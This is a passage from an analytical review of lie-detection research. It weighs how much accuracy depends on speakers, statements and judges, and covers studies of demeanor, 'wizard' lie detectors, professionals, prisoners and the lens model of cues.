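Law and colleagues' results for the German recordings do not separate the speaker from the individual statement, because the analysis counted each recording as a separate speaker. In the first experiment, only two of the ten people appeared more than once.

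The second experiment, with native speakers, came closer to separating the speaker from the statement. The 71 judges in Ulm watched 54 recordings of the same ten people, enough to compare different statements by one speaker. But the 46 judges in Berlin saw only 18 of the recordings, and the published comparison covers only those 18 and again treats each recording as a separate speaker. Law and colleagues note as a limitation that too few speakers both lied and told the truth, and they recommend that future studies use the same people for both.

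Their data do show that recordings can differ widely. In the second experiment, the share of judges who were right ranged from 18% for the hardest recording to 90% for the easiest. Coefficient alpha for these scores was .97, so another group of judges would probably find the same recordings easy and the same ones hard. This doesn't establish that the same speakers would be easy or hard to judge in other recordings.

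After a correction for chance, differences between the 18 recordings explain about 21% of the variance in accuracy. Statements in the Miami videos explain a similar share, but its makeup is different. The German judges called 55% of recordings truthful, so if half were lies, truth bias would account for only about 1 percentage point of the 21. The rest reflects which recordings seemed honest and whether they were. In the first experiment, judges called 49% truthful, so truth bias can't have created the spread there either. These recordings varied much more than the Miami videos did, so the Miami figures may not be typical.

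Round-robin experiments, in which everyone both speaks and judges, are better suited to separating the speaker from the statement because each speaker usually makes several statements. Levine ran one, published in 2016, and generally found more variation among speakers than among judges. The results suggested that one participant was an unusually transparent liar, but one case is weak evidence for a general trait, since someone will always be the most transparent. Levine compared veracity, the speakers' believability and transparency, and the judges' truth bias and accuracy, but did not include individual statements as a component. The apparent differences between speakers may therefore partly be differences between their statements.

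Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, ran a similar experiment with more statements per person. Fifty-one adults sat in small groups, mostly of five, and took turns giving true or false opinions on topics such as a public smoking ban. Speakers learned from a card whether to lie. Each person made 10 or 20 statements, half of them lies, and the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

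Wright and colleagues calculated *d′* for speakers as well as judges, with a low value meaning that a speaker was hard to read. The standard deviation of *d′* was 0.51 among speakers and 0.42 among judges. People who were better at detecting lies also tended to be harder to read, with a correlation of −.35. Wright and colleagues interpret this as a "deception-general" ability that helps with both. Levine's round-robin experiment found no evidence of such an ability.

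Chance explains a good part of the spread among speakers. In a group of five speakers, each received 40 or 80 judgments. Even if all five were equally transparent, *d′* would vary among them with a standard deviation of 0.28 to 0.40. If their statements also differed in difficulty by 20 points, it would be 0.34 to 0.48. In that case, lasting differences between people may explain some of the observed standard deviation of 0.51, but not much.

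This experiment also shows that truth bias isn't constant. The judges knew they were playing a competitive game, and they called only 47% of statements truthful. They were right about 57% of lies and 51% of truths. If each speaker had made only one statement, the liars would have seemed more transparent than the truth-tellers.

### Why a study with few speakers is unstable

Levine, Daiku and Masip used simulations to quantify the risk of using few speakers. The table shows how much average accuracy varied between simulated experiments with 500 judgments each.

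| Speakers | Judges | Standard deviation of average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 250 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 250 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 1 | 3.2 |

With 500 judgments, chance alone would produce about 2.2 points of variation. Any variation beyond that comes from which speakers and judges the computer picked. Relying on one speaker was about twice as risky as relying on one judge, but the difference disappeared once there were at least 20 of each.

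The published standard deviation for one speaker, 6.2 points, is probably too low. Everybody in the data was both a speaker and a judge, so the simulation had to prevent people from judging themselves. In half the runs, it selected the judges first and then drew speakers separately for each judge. A run with "one speaker" could then spread its 500 judgments over many people, which hides the problem the simulation was meant to measure. When every judge assesses the same person, an 8-point spread among speakers plus chance gives a standard deviation of about 8.3 points. Averaging the variance of such runs with that of runs affected only by chance gives a standard deviation of 6.1 points, close to the published figure.

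With a true average accuracy of 55% and a standard deviation of 8.3 points, about 95% of one-speaker studies would report an accuracy between 38% and 72%. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people are good at detecting lies, even if each tested 500 judges.

Levine, Daiku and Masip advise researchers to collect at least 500 judgments and to have each judge make more than one. They suggest using at least 20 speakers with 50 judges to keep results within 10 points of the average. They found no similar advantage in adding speakers when measuring the share of statements judged truthful, because that share varied slightly more between judges than between speakers in these data.

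The simulations do not show whether people or statements cause the instability. The computer picked an answer at random for each pair, so the judges of one speaker responded to a mix of that person's answers. In an ordinary experiment, they would all watch the same recording, and one odd recording would affect every judgment. Law and colleagues' range of 18% to 90% suggests how far off the result could be.

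Recruiting more speakers helps either way, since each new speaker brings new statements. The cause matters when a researcher instead records more statements from the same few people. If Volz and colleagues are right, four statements from each of five speakers should give about as stable an estimate of overall accuracy as one statement from each of 20. But five speakers are too few, no matter how many statements each one gives, if some people really are much more transparent than others.

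### Which parts of the speaker claim survive

The finding that differences between judges matter little has held up best. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, both of Law and colleagues' experiments, and the Miami videos all support it, although they used different speakers and methods. This evidence mostly concerns strangers judging short statements without other information, and it is weakest where lies are so hard to detect that nobody could do well.

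How credible a statement seems also depends partly on the speaker. The meta-analysis's correlation of .39 supports this, as does *Appearing Truthful Generalizes Across Different Deception Situations* (Frank and Ekman, 2004). In that study, the share of observers who judged a person truthful in one situation correlated highly with the share who judged the same person truthful in another. The way the person's face moved seemed to matter, and it was consistent across the two situations. Judgments of the person's facial features did not explain the correlation.

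How much speakers vary in credibility is much less certain. In the meta-analysis, credibility varied more than twice as much as judges' credulity, but in the round-robin data that Levine, Daiku and Masip used, the two varied about equally. In the Miami videos, judges varied far more than speakers. So we can't assume that belief always depends more on the speaker than on the judge. The balance may well depend on how varied the speakers are, and students describing their friends and enemies are not a very varied group.

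The original claim is weakest on detectability, because the apparent differences between speakers disappeared when Volz and colleagues separated speakers from statements. It is too early to conclude that transparent liars don't exist, because the Miami videos contained so few transparent lies. A better test would use ten or more truths and lies from each of many dissimilar speakers, with material on which judges do clearly better than 51%.

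Until someone runs that study, the claim that accuracy depends on the speaker needs narrowing. Judges are more accurate when a believable speaker tells the truth and less accurate when that speaker lies, so changing the speaker can change how often judges catch a lie even if no speaker is easier to read overall.

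## Experiments on speakers who seem honest or dishonest

If judges are right about believable people's truths and wrong about their lies, researchers should be able to raise or lower judges' accuracy by choosing who tells the truth and who lies. Levine, Serota and colleagues (2011) did this in *Sender demeanor*. They collected lies from many different people by tempting students to cheat.

### A trivia game with a chance to cheat

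The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes how Levine's laboratory at Michigan State University made its recordings. Students who thought they were in a study of teamwork each played a ten-question trivia game for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The questions were hard, such as who discovered X-rays, and the players lost money with every miss. During the game, the experimenter left to deal with a supposed emergency. The answers were in a folder within reach, and the partner suggested cheating. Afterwards an interviewer asked the student on camera whether anyone had cheated.

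Unlike speakers in most experiments, these students chose whether to lie. They also had something to lose, yet the researchers still knew the truth because the partner had been in the room. Graham's *Deception detection research* reviews the results for philosophers who study testimony. Of the 126 students in the first version, 30 cheated, of whom 18 denied it and 12 confessed. Seven students who hadn't cheated agreed to record a false confession afterwards. The researchers then showed 27 of the recordings to 127 judges.

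| Recording | Judges who believed it | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|
| True confession | 95% | 95% |
| False confession | 88% | 12% |
| Honest denial | 56% | 56% |
| Lying denial | 47% | 53% |

The four accuracy rates average 54%, the usual figure in the literature, but they combine two kinds of judgment. Judges believed nearly everyone who confessed, presumably because people rarely admit to something they didn't do. The speaker's behavior probably had little effect on these judgments. The denials are a better test of whether judges can read behavior, and judges believed honest students who denied wrongdoing only 9 percentage points more often than liars. Bond and DePaulo's pooled data from 2006 show the same gap.

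### Matched and mismatched speakers

To study demeanor, Levine's team picked speakers whom viewers had repeatedly believed or repeatedly doubted, whether or not the speakers were lying. The team then sorted them into two groups. *Matched* speakers are honest people who seem honest and liars who seem dishonest. *Mismatched* speakers are honest people who seem dishonest and liars who seem honest.

Five experiments, with 30, 113, 182, 30 and 35 participants, compared the two groups. Graham reports very high accuracy for matched speakers and very low accuracy for mismatched ones. Levine cites the design of these experiments as one that reliably produces accuracy below chance. Judges can score far below 50% only if they agree with one another on the wrong answer.

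In the experiment with the largest effect, the difference between matched and mismatched speakers explained 98% of the variance in accuracy. Let *G* be the gap between the average scores in the two conditions, and *s* the standard deviation of the scores within each condition. With equally many scores in each condition,

share of variance explained = (*G*/2)² / [(*G*/2)² + *s*²]

For the difference between conditions to explain 98% of the variance in scores, the gap between the two average scores has to be 14 times the standard deviation within each condition. Suppose judges get 90% right with matched speakers and 10% right with mismatched ones, on tests of 20 statements. Chance alone would give each set of scores a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and the 80-point gap would explain 97% of the variance. A figure of 98% therefore means that scores in the two conditions were very far apart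 and that judges within a condition hardly differed.

The 98% is partly a result of adding up many judgments into one score, which averages out much of the noise, so it doesn't mean that demeanor accounts for 98% of what makes people right or wrong about lies. In the invented example, whether the speaker is matched explains 97% of the variance in total scores but only 64% of the variance in single right-or-wrong answers. The 21% that Volz and colleagues found for individual statements in the Miami videos refers to single answers, so it is not comparable with the 98%.

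Choosing extreme speakers inflates the figure further. Bond and DePaulo (2008) estimated that speaker credibility has a standard deviation of 11.58 points, around an average of 57%. If credibility follows a bell curve, judges believe the most credible tenth of speakers about 77% of the time and the least credible tenth about 37% of the time. If we ignore the small effect of whether a statement is true, a researcher who takes truths from the most credible tenth and lies from the least credible tenth will get an accuracy of about 70%. Swapping the two groups lowers it to about 30%. With speakers picked at random, accuracy would be close to 50%, and demeanor would contribute only a third as much variance.

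The design is also partly circular, because the team chose speakers whom earlier viewers had believed or doubted, and then found that new viewers did the same. This shows that judges agree with one another about how honest someone looks, and that their shared impression can badly mislead them. It is weaker evidence about the speakers themselves, because a student in the trivia game normally gave only one account of whether cheating had occurred, which is too little to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the statement.

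Levine, in *Research Highlights*, says that speakers who seem honest to one audience also tend to seem honest to others, even in different cultures. Frank and Ekman's finding that the same people seemed truthful in two different situations is better evidence for a lasting trait, because different audiences may be judging the same statement. The Miami speakers differed very little in believability, which is evidence that the trait is often weak. These findings are compatible with the 2011 experiments, because a trait that barely matters in an ordinary group of students can matter a great deal among the most and least convincing people in a large collection.

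### How the mix of speakers changes the result

The extreme conditions also suggest why ordinary accuracy is so unremarkable. If judges are right about matched speakers 90% of the time and about mismatched speakers 10% of the time, a test with 55% matched speakers will produce an average of

0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 10% = 54%

Judges in this example hardly ever guess. Most of their answers can be predicted from how honest the speaker seems, and their average accuracy is near 50% only because judging this way produces nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

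In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) uses this reasoning to explain why experiments on intuition contradict one another. He argues that judges who use intuition rely more on demeanor, so they do better when most speakers happen to be matched and worse when most are mismatched. An experiment with only a few speakers could find either result.

Levine's example is an experiment by Stel and colleagues in which distrustful judges rated honest people as more deceitful than liars, by as much as 2.09 standard deviations. Stel and colleagues attribute this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine objects that such beliefs mostly concern behavior that does little to distinguish liars from honest people, so relying on them should bring accuracy close to chance, not far below it. He thinks only an unusual set of speakers could produce so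 large a reversal. His objection is plausible, but he makes it in a commentary and did not reanalyze the data. Repeating the experiment with many more speakers would show whether he is right.

### What believable speakers do

Three further studies in *Sender demeanor* examined how more and less believable speakers behave. They identified 11 behaviors and impressions, which Graham lists:

| Speakers who seem honest | Speakers who seem dishonest |
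|---|---|
| Are confident and composed | Avoid eye contact |
| Are pleasant and friendly | Hesitate and answer slowly |
| Are engaged and involved | Sound uncertain |
| Give plausible explanations | Fidget with hands or feet |
| | Seem tense, nervous and anxious |
| | Change in demeanor during the conversation |
| | Express uncertainty in words |

According to Levine, the items tend to occur together, and viewers respond to the combination more than to any one of them.

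The list describes well what people find believable, but some of its items are observers' impressions rather than behaviors that can be counted. An observer who already finds a speaker honest may well also rate them as friendlier and more composed, which would make the items correlate more strongly than the behaviors do. "Gives plausible explanations" is also hard to reconcile with Levine's later view that plausibility belongs to the content of a statement. If speakers seem honest partly because their stories make sense, the index measures more than demeanor. Other researchers need Levine's permission to check this with the same index, because he has copyrighted it.

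Live games give some support to the idea that demeanor affects suspicion. *How the Brunswikian Lens Model Illustrates the Relationship Between Physiological and Behavioral* analyzes a game in which some players were secretly Spies and the rest were Villagers. The more composed and affectionate a player seemed, the smaller the share of Villagers who thought that player was a Spy. Seeming dominant, involved, trustworthy or similar to the Villagers also lowered suspicion, but less. The analysis used the players' secret roles to estimate the effect of each impression, which works only if being a Spy arouses suspicion through that impression alone. Spies' actions in the game might also arouse suspicion, so the estimates probably don't isolate the effect of demeanor.

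Van Swol, Braun and Kolb used another game in *Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*. One player divided a sum of money with a second player, who didn't know how large the sum was, so the first could lie about it. Some pairs met in person and others used text chat. Recipients became more suspicious when the player dividing the money seemed to have a dishonest demeanor. Demeanor therefore affects people in a conversation with money at stake, not only people watching strangers on video with nothing at stake. The text chat is useful because it removes the face and voice, so any impression of the other player has to come from the words and their timing.

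People can also change their demeanor on purpose. In four experiments on persuasion, speakers who tried to be more convincing by changing how they sounded, for example in pitch or volume, influenced listeners' attitudes and choices. Listeners could sometimes tell what the speaker was doing, but the attempt still worked because the speaker seemed more confident and no less sincere. The experiments didn't study lying, so they don't show that a nervous liar could achieve the same effect.

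### A few transparent liars, or many slightly unconvincing ones

If demeanor has so little to do with honesty, something else has to explain why judges do better than chance at all. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, proposes that a small proportion of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away. Most others lie well enough, and how honest they seem is unrelated to whether they are lying. If 8% of speakers give themselves away and judges are right half the time about the rest, then

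0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 50% = 54%

The 8% has to be a share of all the speakers in the test, including those telling the truth. Bad liars give themselves away only when they lie, and half the statements in a standard test are true, so about 16% of the lies must be obvious. Truth bias lowers this slightly, to the one lie in seven given earlier for the 2006 data. The same calculation gives about one in six for the lying denials in the trivia game.

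Graham describes liars in Levine's recordings who blush bright red, laugh uncontrollably or cannot finish the sentence, and says that all the judges caught them. But this doesn't prove that such liars account for the whole 4-point margin over chance. The margin could also arise if faint signs made almost every lie slightly less convincing than the truth. Either explanation can produce an average accuracy of 54%, so the average alone cannot distinguish between them.

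The two explanations make different predictions about very cautious judges. Suppose researchers tell judges to say "lie" only when they are almost sure, so that they wrongly accuse very few honest people. The judges would still catch obvious liars, but faint signs would no longer be enough. The table compares two cases, using the average sensitivity (*d′*) of 0.24 from the 2006 data. In the first, one lie in seven is obvious and the rest are as believable as truths. In the second, all lies are slightly less convincing than truths.

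| Honest speakers wrongly accused | Lies caught if a few are obvious | Lies caught if all are slightly unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 48% | 48% |
| 10% | 23% | 15% |
| 1% | 15% | 2% |

At the threshold judges normally use (the top row), the predictions of the two explanations look identical. At the strictest threshold, they differ by a factor of about eight. An experiment could test this by asking judges to rate how sure they are, but it would need hundreds of different lies, because with 20 lies one explanation predicts three obvious lies and the other predicts none or one. It would also need several lies from each speaker, to distinguish speakers whose lies are usually obvious from speakers who happened to tell one obvious lie.

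A third possibility is that most liars show signs, but each liar shows different ones. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, describes recordings of two speakers who each told four truths and four lies. Researchers coded eight behaviors. Four of them differed between truths and lies, by 0.20 to 0.35 standard deviations. Seven differed between the two speakers, by 0.41 to 2.72 standard deviations. Four behaviors also varied between statements by the same speaker, even when both statements were true or both were lies. Judges who noticed that one speaker fidgeted more than the other would mostly have learned about that person's habits.

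Levine also discusses a meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, who found that a formula combining all the behaviors coded in each study could sort truths from lies with 68% accuracy on average. This is weaker evidence that most lies leave some trace than it seems, because researchers usually fit the formula to the same statements that it then sorts. A formula tuned to the quirks of a few dozen recordings will look more accurate than it is. Levine thinks this explains much of the result, since a behavior that helps separate truths from lies in one study tends to fail or even point the other way in the next. The 68% is therefore probably too high, and a judge meeting a speaker for the first time couldn't use such a formula anyway.

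The evidence so far supports the existence of a few obvious liars better than the claim that they explain all of the accuracy above chance. That claim is also hard to reconcile with people's freedom to choose whether to lie. As Graham notes, people who know they lie badly may avoid lying, while people with an honest demeanor may lie more because they get away with it. In the trivia game, bad liars could have refused to cheat, and 12 of the 30 who did cheat confessed. If the worst liars had refused or confessed, the remaining lies should have been harder to catch than lies that a researcher assigns. Yet the gap between honest and lying denials was the usual 9 points. With only 18 liars, though, one or two obvious ones could have produced that gap.

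### The cost to honest people who seem dishonest

Speakers whose demeanor doesn't match their honesty include both convincing liars and honest people who seem dishonest. Research on lie detection tends to treat the liars as the main danger, but a judge who trusts demeanor can also do serious harm to the honest people.

One common reason speakers seem dishonest is that they badly want to be believed. Bond and DePaulo concluded that people with a motive to be believed look more deceptive whether or not they are lying. Graham gives their average figure for judges' accuracy as 53.3% for motivated lies and 53.4% for unmotivated ones. Having something at stake therefore seems to make speakers less credible without making their lies easier to detect. Innocent suspects have as much at stake as guilty ones, and possibly less practice at hiding nerves.

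An interviewer's questions can make honest people look dishonest. After asking students in the trivia game whether they had cheated, some interviewers followed up with "Why should I believe you?" The National Communication Association reports that judges who watched these interviews were right 50% of the time or less. The question caught honest students off guard, and they looked guilty as they struggled to answer. When the interviewer instead asked what the student's partner was going to say, accuracy rose to 70%. Honest students knew the answer and cheaters didn't. The students in both cases came from the same experiment, which suggests that a mismatch between demeanor and honesty can come from the situation as well as from the person.

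Judges' expectations can also lead them to misjudge speakers. In another of the laboratory's experiments, some people watched *Lie to Me*, a television drama about a psychologist who solves crimes by reading body language. They were then no better at catching lies than people who had watched a different crime drama or no show, but they misjudged honest speakers more often.

Some honest people are at risk of being disbelieved in almost any interview. Graham describes a survey of 4,840 people in 75 countries in which 64% answered an open question about how to spot a liar by saying that liars avoid eye contact, although eye contact is unrelated to lying. Anyone who habitually looks away can seem dishonest to people who believe this. Levine cites Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), whose title states that autistic adults may be "erroneously perceived as deceptive and lacking credibility", and elsewhere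 mentions that honest statements by people with social anxiety may also seem false. He gives himself as another example, because he has no visual memory and couldn't describe in visual detail something he had really seen. An interviewer who expected such detail from honest witnesses might doubt him.

In a field study of real encounters between police and citizens, frequent smiling, gaze aversion, hand gestures and disrupted speech did not reliably indicate involvement in crime. People differed a great deal in how often they showed these behaviors, so an officer who relied on such behaviors would mostly be selecting people by their manner.

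The standard example of an honest person who seems dishonest is Amanda Knox, an American student in Italy who spent about four years in prison for a murder before Italy's highest court finally cleared her. Graham, following the writer Malcolm Gladwell, blames her demeanor for the police's certainty that she was guilty. Gladwell's opposite case is Bernard Madoff, whose trustworthy manner helped him run a multibillion-dollar fraud and repeatedly fool professional investigators. Both cases show how long a wrong impression can last when many people share it, but two cases can't show how often such errors happen, and other things also went wrong in both.

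Asking more people does not solve the problem. Bond and DePaulo's 2008 estimates imply that a judge would believe an honest person near the bottom of the credibility range only about 38% of the time. If 11 judges vote independently, the majority will call this person a liar about 80% of the time. The same panel would believe an honest person of average credibility nearly 80% of the time. A majority vote makes the judges' usual verdict more likely, so it helps honest people who seem honest and hurts those who don't.

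## Studies of judges: professionals, top scorers and the use of context

If ordinary judges all get the same wrong impression of a speaker, adding more of them doesn't help, but one exceptional judge might. Researchers have looked for such people by testing thousands of volunteers. They have also tested whether police officers, therapists and others who deal with liars at work detect lies better than other people do.

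### The search for "wizards"

In 2004, the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported finding 29 people with an exceptional ability to detect lies, whom they called "wizards". Payne's *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it* gives the count as 31 out of more than 13,000 people tested. The count had reached 50 by the time of O'Sullivan's *Is Le Mot Juste?* (2013).

The volunteers watched up to three sets of videos. In one set people stated opinions, in another they said whether they had stolen $50, and in the third they described their feelings. Paul Ekman Group's *Wizards of Lie Detection* describes a test with ten speakers, half of them lying. In the original screening, people who correctly judged at least nine of the ten opinion statements went on to the other two tests. A wizard had to score at least 80% on two of the three tests. Average scores were close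 to 50%.

Charles Bond, DePaulo's co-author on the meta-analyses, and Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain these results. The argument is easy to check. For someone who guesses on ten statements, there are 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Eleven of them have nine or ten right, so a guesser has a 1.1% chance of passing the opinion test. Another 45 have exactly eight right, so the chance of scoring at least 80% on any one test is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. The chance of doing so on at least one of the two later tests is

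1 − (1 − 0.055)² = 10.6%

Multiplying 1.1% by 10.6% gives about 0.11%, so if 13,000 people were all guessing, about 15 would qualify as "wizards". The table shows the same calculation for judges with the ordinary accuracy of 54%.

| True accuracy of every judge | Pass the opinion test | Then pass at least one other test | Expected "wizards" among 13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 10.6% | 15 |
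| 54% | 2.0% | 17.0% | 44 |

The actual count of 31 lies between these figures, so it is no evidence of exceptional skill. The calculation assumes that all the statements were equally hard. If their difficulty had a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected numbers would fall by about half, and 31 would be somewhat more than chance predicts, though most of the people on the list could still be there by luck.

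The same caution applies to the Paul Ekman Group's statement that only about 5% of people did better than chance on its test. If "better than chance" meant eight or more right, about 5% of people would do that by guessing. The group also has a financial interest in the claim, because it sells training in reading facial expressions.

### Evidence that luck does not explain everything

Counting wizards can't settle the dispute, but two details in O'Sullivan's account are harder to explain by luck.

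O'Sullivan reports that none of the thousands of college students tested met the standard. Students should be as likely as anyone else to pass by luck. If 3,000 students had gone through the same screening, chance would have produced three to ten wizards, or perhaps half that many if the statements varied in difficulty. Finding none is mildly surprising if high-scoring students had the same opportunity to take the later tests.

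The other detail concerns which tests the wizards did well on:

| | Opinions | Theft | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 police professionals | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| 10 therapists and psychologists | 89% | 61% | 82% |

Most of these scores are high because O'Sullivan and Ekman selected people who scored well. But nearly all the police seem to have qualified through the tests on opinions and theft, so selection should have had little effect on their scores on the feelings test. If they had qualified by luck alone, those scores would be near the test's average of about 50%, but they averaged 69%. Luck also wouldn't explain why police did better on theft and therapists did better on feelings, unless a person's occupation affected which tests they took or how they qualified.

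These numbers suggest that some of the wizards had real skill, but less than their qualifying scores imply. The two groups averaged 69% and 61% on the test that mattered least for selection, and those averages are probably a better guide to their accuracy on new material than the scores of 80% or more that qualified them as wizards.

The small spread among judges in the meta-analysis, which Bond and DePaulo put at 0.80 points, doesn't rule out rare talent either. Suppose 31 people in 13,000 had a true accuracy of 85% and everyone else had 54%. The standard deviation across all 13,000 would be about 1.5 points, within the range of one to four points that the wider evidence supports. A study of typical judges could easily miss such people.

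### Two officers who did well twice

Retesting top scorers can help separate skill from luck, because a lucky score should not repeat. In one study that did this, students and law enforcement personnel judged videos of paroled felons making true and false statements. The two people who stood out were both Native American women working as correctional officers for the US Bureau of Indian Affairs. They scored over 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second.

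This is better evidence than a high score picked out of a large group. If the second assessment had contained only 20 statements, a guesser would have had about one chance in 5,000 of getting 18 or more right. A signal detection analysis also showed that the officers had high sensitivity and no bias toward either answer. Eye tracking suggested that they made fast decisions using nonverbal behavior.

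Still, the officers dealt with people like the speakers in these videos at work, so the result may reflect familiarity with how felons talk and behave. Two people are also too few to show how common such skill is. *The reliability of lie detection performance*, the retest study described earlier, also found that scores were stable on one narrow kind of lie but not on another.

### Occupation, age and experience

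O'Sullivan objected to Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis in 2008 because most of the judges were students, with little life experience, feedback or motivation to help them. O'Sullivan also argued that most of the lies mattered so little to the speakers that they may have shown few of the signs of emotion or mental effort that a good judge could use.

Aamodt and Custer pooled 108 studies with 16,537 people and found that accuracy in detecting lies was not significantly related to age, experience, education or sex. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students and other citizens. In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 data, people with relevant occupations differed from everyone else in accuracy by only 0.02 standard deviations.

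Unreliable tests make correlations between judges' traits and their skill hard to see. Coefficient alpha for judge ability was about .13, so a trait perfectly correlated with real skill would correlate only about .36 (√.13) with test scores, and a trait with a true correlation of .30 would correlate about .11. With thousands of judges, though, even .11 should be detectable, so the absence of any clear relationship suggests that age or years on the job have little to do with accuracy in the usual experiments.

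Professionals may have a small advantage with some speakers. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarizes a meta-analysis of adults judging children, in which social workers, police officers and teachers slightly outperformed laypeople. Overall, the adults correctly judged 63.8% of the children's truths and 47.5% of their lies.

Working with suspects may change how often people say "lie" more than how often they are right. O'Sullivan cites research in which police tended to presume that the people they interviewed were lying, even after researchers told them otherwise. An officer with this tendency can catch more lies than a trusting student without being better at telling lies from truths.

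The objection about low stakes is harder to dismiss, since laboratories can't ethically threaten anyone with prison. But judges in the 2006 data did no better with motivated liars than with unmotivated ones. *The truth about lies* (2010), a review of high-stakes deception, describes police who scored close to chance when judging real public pleas. Aamodt and Custer also questioned the realism of most experiments, because in ordinary life people often catch a lie when the story makes no sense or contradicts an earlier one, and most experiments give judges nothing to compare.

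### Prisoners as judges

People in prison have many opportunities to practice lying and to be lied to. If experience improved lie detection, they might be good at it.

Turi (2025), in *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison*, tested 80 Romanian prisoners and 60 people from the community. They played the game that Wright and colleagues had used, in groups of six, taking turns to give true or false opinions and judging whether the others were lying.

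Dolan (2025) reports in *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* that the prisoners were less accurate. Both groups had a truth bias, although Turi had thought that prison life might make inmates suspicious. Among prisoners, those who scored higher on deceitfulness (−.22), physical aggression (−.26) or difficulty recognizing or describing their own feelings (−.26) were less accurate. The deceitfulness result is the most surprising, given the popular idea that it takes a liar to catch one. The usual personality measures, such as extraversion and agreeableness, were unrelated to accuracy.

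One sign that experience might help was that prisoners who had returned to prison after an earlier sentence were slightly better judges than the rest. But Turi tested many traits in a group of only 80 people, so some of these correlations could easily be due to chance.

Another weakness of the comparison is that prisoners presumably judged other prisoners, while people from the community judged one another. The prisoners' lower accuracy could therefore mean either that they were worse judges or that their speakers were harder to judge. All the community members also wore face masks because of the pandemic, but only 43 of the prisoners did. Masks had no significant effect on accuracy, though they made judges more trusting.

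Wright and colleagues found that better judges were also harder to read as speakers. Turi found a weaker link between the two in the community group, with a correlation of −.28 (95% interval from −.52 to −.02), and a correlation of .04 among prisoners. If a general talent for deception exists, it doesn't seem to appear in every group.

### Why skill has little to work with

Judges can make mistakes because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tried to separate these explanations in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*

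They first collected results on 66 cues from 153 groups of speakers to find out what makes people seem deceptive. Seeming incompetent correlated most strongly with being judged deceptive, followed by giving a statement without any context and seeming ambivalent. Eye contact had a correlation of only −.15 with judgments of deception, although people around the world name gaze aversion as the main sign of lying. People evidently don't report accurately which cues influence their judgments.

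Hartwig and Bond then compared these results with research on how liars actually behave. For the 57 cues with enough data on both, the cues that made people seem deceptive also tended to accompany real lies, with a correlation of .59. In 25 groups of speakers for which the same study had measured both, the correlation was .72. Judges generally used the right cues but gave them far too much weight, since the average correlation, ignoring direction, was .25 between the cues and judgments but only .09 between the cues and actual lying.

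To find out what limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used the *lens model*, a standard way of studying judgments that people make from uncertain signs. A doctor diagnosing an illness from symptoms is in the same position as a judge looking for lies. If certain errors are unrelated to each other, the correlation between judgments and the truth is the product of three numbers:

accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict judgments) × (how closely the two predictions match)

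.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The last number would be 1 if judges gave the cues exactly the right relative weights. The table compares these figures with averages from 249 studies of other kinds of judgment.

| | Lie detection | Other judgments |
|---|---|---|
| How well cues predict the truth | .36 | .80 |
| How well cues predict judgments | .63 | .81 |
| Match between the two | .93 | .80 |
| Accuracy | .21 | .56 |

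Lie detection has unusually weak cues. Teaching judges to weight the cues perfectly would raise the accuracy correlation only from .21 to .23. If the cues were as informative as in other fields and the judges stayed the same, the correlation would be .47 (.80 × .63 × .93).

Hartwig and Bond calculated the .93 figure from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies, so it is less certain than it looks. When they allowed the errors to be related, as they slightly are in other fields, the match fell to between .73 and .86. Even in that range, weak cues are still the main problem.

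Studies of this kind commonly score a speaker by averaging the impressions of many judges, which cancels out individual quirks. A group can weight the cues well on average even if some of its members weight them badly. The analysis explains why judges do poorly as a group, but it provides less evidence about how much one judge could outperform another.

It also covers only the behaviors that researchers thought to code. O'Sullivan argues that expert judges notice when something a person says or does doesn't fit that person's age, class or personality. A researcher counting gestures or details would miss this. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on interviews with wizards about their methods. People are often wrong about how they make these judgments, as the eye contact result shows.

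If the cues are weak, knowing more about them should help only a little. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people whether liars show more or less of 17 verbal features, such as detail and contradictions. Each person then judged four truths and four lies about unpleasant experiences. People with more correct beliefs rated truths as slightly more credible (a correlation of .136). Correct beliefs were not significantly related to how credible people rated lies, or to their accuracy on truths or lies when they had to choose between "truth" and "lie".

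The study was a weak test of expertise because it included hardly any experts. People judged an average of 5.5 of the 17 features correctly, roughly what they would get by picking at random among "more", "less" and "no difference". They got 59% of truths and 38% of lies right, which averages just under 50%. The study shows that ordinary variation in people's knowledge matters little, but not how well someone who knew all 17 answers would do.

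### Judges who know something about the case

Judges can be more accurate when they have more than the speaker's behavior to go on. Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave some judges useful background, such as what people normally do in a situation or a preliminary report on a criminal case. These judges averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 57% for judges without it. If real ability has a standard deviation of 3 points, the 18-point gain is six times as large, so giving an ordinary judge a relevant fact would help far more than replacing that judge with a very good one.

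Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) note in *Overlooking the Obvious* that judges in one of Blair's studies did not benefit from knowing what was normal in the situation. Judges improved in a later study, after the researchers had motivated them and explained what the information meant.

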